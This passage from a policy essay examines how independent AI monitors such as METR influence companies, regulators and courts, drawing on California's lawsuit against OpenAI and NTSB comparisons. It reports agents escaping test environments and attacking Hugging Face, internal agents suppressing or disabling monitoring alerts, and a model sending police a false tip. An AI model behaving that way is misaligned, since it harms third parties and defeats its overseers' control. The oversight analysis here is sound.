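Auditors can share developers' outlook whoever funds them, because people who understand frontier AI well enough to audit it have often worked for a developer or will later. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the supervisor they propose would depend on the laboratories for expertise as well as access, and aim only to make that dependence smaller and easier to see.

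Daily contact can have a similar effect. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because the auditors in Gujarat changed their reports when the incentives changed. But they spent about three days a year at each plant, while METR's six staff at Anthropic share an office with the people whose work they assess.

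An assessor may also worry that a company will suffer for being open. Public reports of safety incidents can lead to hostile coverage, as Brundage and colleagues note, and that can tempt assessors to soften their conclusions. METR admitted to a similar worry while drafting its OpenAI report, although OpenAI paid it no fee.

Secure funding doesn't make a body willing to use its full powers either. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, is funded by fees and levies on the firms it supervises and has broad legal powers. It raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of those powers, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

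Finally, assessors' existing beliefs about AI can affect their conclusions. Two people with no financial interest in OpenAI could read the same 1,300 transcripts and give different accounts of what the agents were trying to do, if one believes that AI may kill everyone and the other thinks the danger is mostly hype. A levy won't change that, and it would help more to give the same evidence to two teams with different expectations, have them write their conclusions separately, and publish both.

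## How findings lead to decisions when the monitor cannot give orders

A monitor can have secure funding, full access and freedom to publish and still have no effect, because its findings change something only when a company, regulator, legislature, court, insurer or customer decides to use them.

A decision can follow a monitor's finding without resulting from it, so monitors can easily get too much credit. The best evidence of influence is that the decision-maker cites the finding as a reason, or that the decision uses something only the finding contained. Dates can only rule influence out. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face. The coalition had made its demand by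 early August 2026, and METR didn't publish its investigation until 26 August, so the investigation can't have prompted the demand.

### Who acts on a finding

Companies can act fastest. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that nobody had detected the first three when they happened. OpenAI's announcement clearly prompted the search, but OpenAI is a competitor, not an independent monitor. METR's best-documented effect on OpenAI was smaller. Its draft report led the company to supply more transcripts.

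It is harder to tell what led to OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI announced them in the same week that California sued it, so the suit probably came too late to have started the negotiations. OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House accord, though ITPro reads the announcement as an admission that political pressure forced it to act. METR's report and Altman's September pledge may also have contributed.

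A monitor's findings can lead a regulator or enforcement body to open a case. In January 2026 California's attorney general began investigating sexual images of real people made with Grok, xAI's model. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes this as an investigation into "reports" of such material. The January announcement cited an analysis of 20,000 images, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit with no legal powers, had just published an analysis with the same figures, which is fairly good evidence that a monitor influenced an enforcement body.

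The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies shows why it is risky to infer what caused a decision from the order of events. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes the inquiry as following the Hugging Face incident, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

Legislators sometimes say publicly whose advice shaped a bill. In June 2025 a group of experts appointed at Governor Newsom's request published principles for governing frontier AI, without supporting or opposing any bill. State senator Scott Wiener amended Senate Bill 53 to reflect their report and said so publicly, and Newsom signed it in September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A July draft would also have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that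 requirement. The experts influenced the law, but the legislature chose which of their ideas to use.

Insurers have had less information to act on. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer can use them without knowing anything about a particular model's safety. Freedman and Hadfield, who promote licensed verifiers, argue that insurers can't price catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outside assessment to base a price on.

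Customers can set conditions too. In February 2025 the Australian government banned products made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its own devices, citing a threat and risk analysis. But it didn't publish the analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence supported the ban.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The case is mainly about models in training and testing. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs of escaping agents for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.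 (Freedman and Hadfield write that OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity too, so the two sides may dispute this.)

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order changes, take any profits OpenAI made from the conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

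The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for the company. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled customers, the penalties would total $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

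OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the number is higher than outside researchers had found on their own.

The complaint does use some of outsiders' work. Its introduction credits "OpenAI and third parties" with finding further attacks, without naming the third parties. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, lists other figures from the complaint, including the numbers of agents on the message board and in the attack, which match METR's findings. But OpenAI published its own technical report the same day as METR's, so the match doesn't show which report Bonta's lawyers used.

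Much of the rest relies on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta compares the company's conduct with the monitoring it promised in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

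Bonta has a good legal reason to prefer OpenAI's words to METR's. California courts generally exclude out-of-court statements that a party offers as proof of what they assert, but make an exception for the opposing party's own statements. Bonta can therefore use OpenAI's reports against it fairly easily. METR's report would face more objections, especially since AI agents wrote much of the underlying analysis. Bonta could call the investigators as witnesses, or obtain the original transcripts and have an expert study them. METR's report would then mainly help the state decide which records to ask for.

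So far the state seems to have seen less than METR, which got transcripts, messages and conversations with staff, all by consent. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and complains that OpenAI has produced public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Compelling evidence can be slow when a company resists, but it can eventually obtain more than consent does, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records it wants to withhold. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, thinks the case could produce a fuller account of what happened, though a settlement could prevent that.

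OpenAI also uses outsiders' work in its defence. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published "detailed technical and independent reports" since the incident. One side can therefore use work like METR's as evidence of harm and the other as evidence of openness, which suggests that the findings didn't commit METR to either side's conclusion about the law.

Lawsuits can also draw on journalists' findings. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening of their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies largely on news stories, including one about an Anthropic model that sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations.

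### A duty to respond

Lawsuits are an expensive way to get an answer to a finding. Under a duty to respond, the recipient may reject the finding but must say why. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar inside AI companies, where anyone who overrides a serious warning would have to give written reasons. If the decision turned out badly, reviewers would ask whether it had been reasonable given those reasons. HIIG wants formal links between observatories and government, such as mandatory consultation, and a duty to respond would be a practical link of this kind.

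The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. The Board can subpoena records and witnesses and make recommendations, but it can't change a safety rule, ground an aircraft or fine an airline.

Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation and rail regulators, 90 days to answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, give a timetable for whatever it accepts, and explain any refusal. The Board publishes the answer and rates it acceptable or unacceptable.

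Since 1967 the Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and it judges that more than 80 per cent led to acceptable action. That rate is impressive for a body that can't regulate, but it doesn't measure influence, because the Board grades the responses itself, it may avoid recommendations that nobody would accept, and some recipients would have made the change anyway. In March 2025, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people, the Board urged the aviation regulator to close a helicopter route when planes were using certain runways. The Transportation Secretary agreed the same day. But the regulator had already restricted helicopters there after the crash, so the recommendation probably did more to make the change permanent than to start it.

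The legal duty to respond doesn't cover private companies. In 2017 the Board asked six carmakers to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five replied, but Tesla still hadn't four years later, when the Board's chair wrote to Elon Musk about it. A similar duty for AI would have to bind developers as well as government departments, or the company with the most to explain could stay silent.

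A duty to respond would also need a different form for monitors that make no recommendations. In the earlier example, an agent escaped its restrictions in 14 of 2,000 test runs. A useful duty would require the developer to say whether it accepts the count, what it will do, if anything, and by when. The developer could satisfy a vaguer duty by replying that it has noted the result. Under the more specific duty, it might answer that it accepts the 14 escapes but will release the agent anyway, because the product has no internet access. Outsiders could then check whether the product still has no internet access. The European Commission could answer the qualified alerts from its scientific panel in the same way.

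### Lagrådet

Sweden's Council on Legislation, Lagrådet, examines draft laws before they reach parliament. Its members are current or former judges of the country's two supreme courts, and its opinions are not binding. Under the constitution, the government should seek an opinion on several important kinds of law. The Swedish rule differs from the American one in that the government must give parliament its reasons for not seeking an opinion.

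When the Council gives an opinion, the government prints it with the bill, so members of parliament can see the criticism next to the government's case. In 2018 the Council warned that a bill to let thousands of young asylum seekers stay while they finished school had reached the limit of acceptable drafting. Parliament passed it anyway. Elected politicians had read the warning and decided that helping the young people mattered more, though critics could call the outcome a failure.

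The Council's questions would suit an AI monitor better than the NTSB's recommendations. The Council considers whether a draft fits the constitution, whether its provisions are consistent, and whether it is likely to achieve its stated purpose. It has no mandate to judge whether the purpose is worthwhile. A monitor could similarly check whether a company's safeguards achieve the company's own stated aim, and leave others to argue about the aim. But the Council can also advise against a bill, which goes further than a purely factual finding.

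### Prescriptive and binding are separate properties

The NTSB's recommendations are prescriptive, but nobody has to follow them. A purely factual finding, on the other hand, can have automatic legal effects. For example, US Social Security pensions rise each year by a legal formula based on a consumer price index. The statisticians who calculate the index report only how prices changed.

| | Not binding | Binding |
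|---|---|---|
| States only what is the case | A UN panel finding | A price index that sets pension increases |
| States what someone should do | An NTSB recommendation | An AI Office order to withdraw a model |

A monitor without binding power can still make recommendations, as the NTSB does. Even a monitor that makes no recommendations can have a great deal of power if a law attaches consequences to its numbers.

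### Does giving up power protect neutrality?

Under Stigler's theory of regulation, an industry has less to gain from capturing a monitor that can't coerce anyone. Such a monitor also has no rules of its own to defend. An aviation regulator that investigates a crash may have to criticise its own earlier approval of the aircraft, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can blame the regulator. Congress took the Board out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 largely to avoid this conflict of interest.

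Companies may also be more open if a finding has fewer consequences. Federal law keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can use its investigators' factual reports. No such rule protects a company that invites METR. If Bonta wins with the help of METR's work, other companies' lawyers may advise them against inviting it. A similar rule for AI monitors would make access easier to get, but it would also weaken one of the few ways a finding can lead to a remedy.

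Governments also interfere with powerless bodies, which is evidence against the argument. In May 2025 the White House removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. In August Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which only counts jobs and prices, hours after it published weak employment figures. He called the figures rigged without giving evidence. The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, even though CAISI couldn't block models.

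METR couldn't give orders, but it still had to worry about future access. The NTSB worries less about access because it can subpoena the evidence it needs. A monitor is probably more neutral without the power to make decisions, but a legal right to evidence would make it less dependent on the companies it examines.

### Findings that people ignore

A monitor without powers can recommend the right measure for decades before anyone adopts it, and with AI that could easily be too late. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for equipment that automatically stops a train when its driver makes a dangerous mistake. Congress required it only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. A duty to respond to the NTSB's recommendations would not have forced anyone to buy the equipment.

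Defenders of monitors can fairly reply that the long record of recommendations gave Congress something specific to require when it was ready to act. But recommendations only work this way when another body has the power to require action. When a danger can't wait, the monitor needs a quick way to reach a regulator that can order a halt. Publishing each unanswered finding with the number of days since it was made would at least make delays visible.

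### Thresholds set in advance

Another way to stop people ignoring findings is to decide beforehand what will follow from them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by a fixed amount. People set the limit while they are calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic. The objection is that this turns a measurement into an order. If a law bans the release of any agent that escapes more than 10 times in 2,000 runs, a monitor who reports 14 escapes has in effect banned that agent's release.

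Even small choices by the monitor can then decide whether the release goes ahead. Classifying four borderline runs as harmless would reduce the count to 10 and allow it. Chance also affects the result. If runs are independent, an agent with a long-term escape rate of 0.7 per cent still has about an 18 per cent chance of passing this test, and one with a rate of 0.4 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of failing it.

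People who produce official figures can face severe pressure. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistics office during its debt crisis, put the 2009 government deficit at 15.4 per cent of national income, far above the EU's 3 per cent limit. The EU's statisticians accepted the figure, but Greek prosecutors pursued Georgiou over it for years.

When crossing a threshold triggers a consequence, whoever set the threshold gives the order, not the monitor, and voters can hold a legislature responsible for the limits it sets. The monitor would still face pressure, but publishing the rules for borderline cases before testing starts and having a second team repeat any result near the limit would help. Instead of a ban, crossing the threshold could require the developer to explain itself within a week and pause the release until a regulator has read the explanation.

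### Softened and sharpened wording

A monitor that can foresee the consequences of a finding may soften its wording. The World Health Organization did not declare the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency until August 2014, months after it had spread across borders. Internal documents later showed that officials worried in June that a declaration could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. Their concern was understandable, but it meant that a judgement about consequences delayed a statement about the disease.

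Even a monitor without formal power may be tempted to soften its findings, because they can still move share prices, start lawsuits and end access agreements. A monitor that expects to be ignored may instead be tempted to make a finding sound more alarming than the evidence justifies. Fixed wording for levels of probability limits both temptations, as long as the monitor also publishes the number. The monitor should also keep staff who negotiate access from working on the draft. A duty to respond to findings would help a little too, because a monitor that expects a written answer has less reason to exaggerate, and less to fear from writing plainly if that answer is the first consequence.
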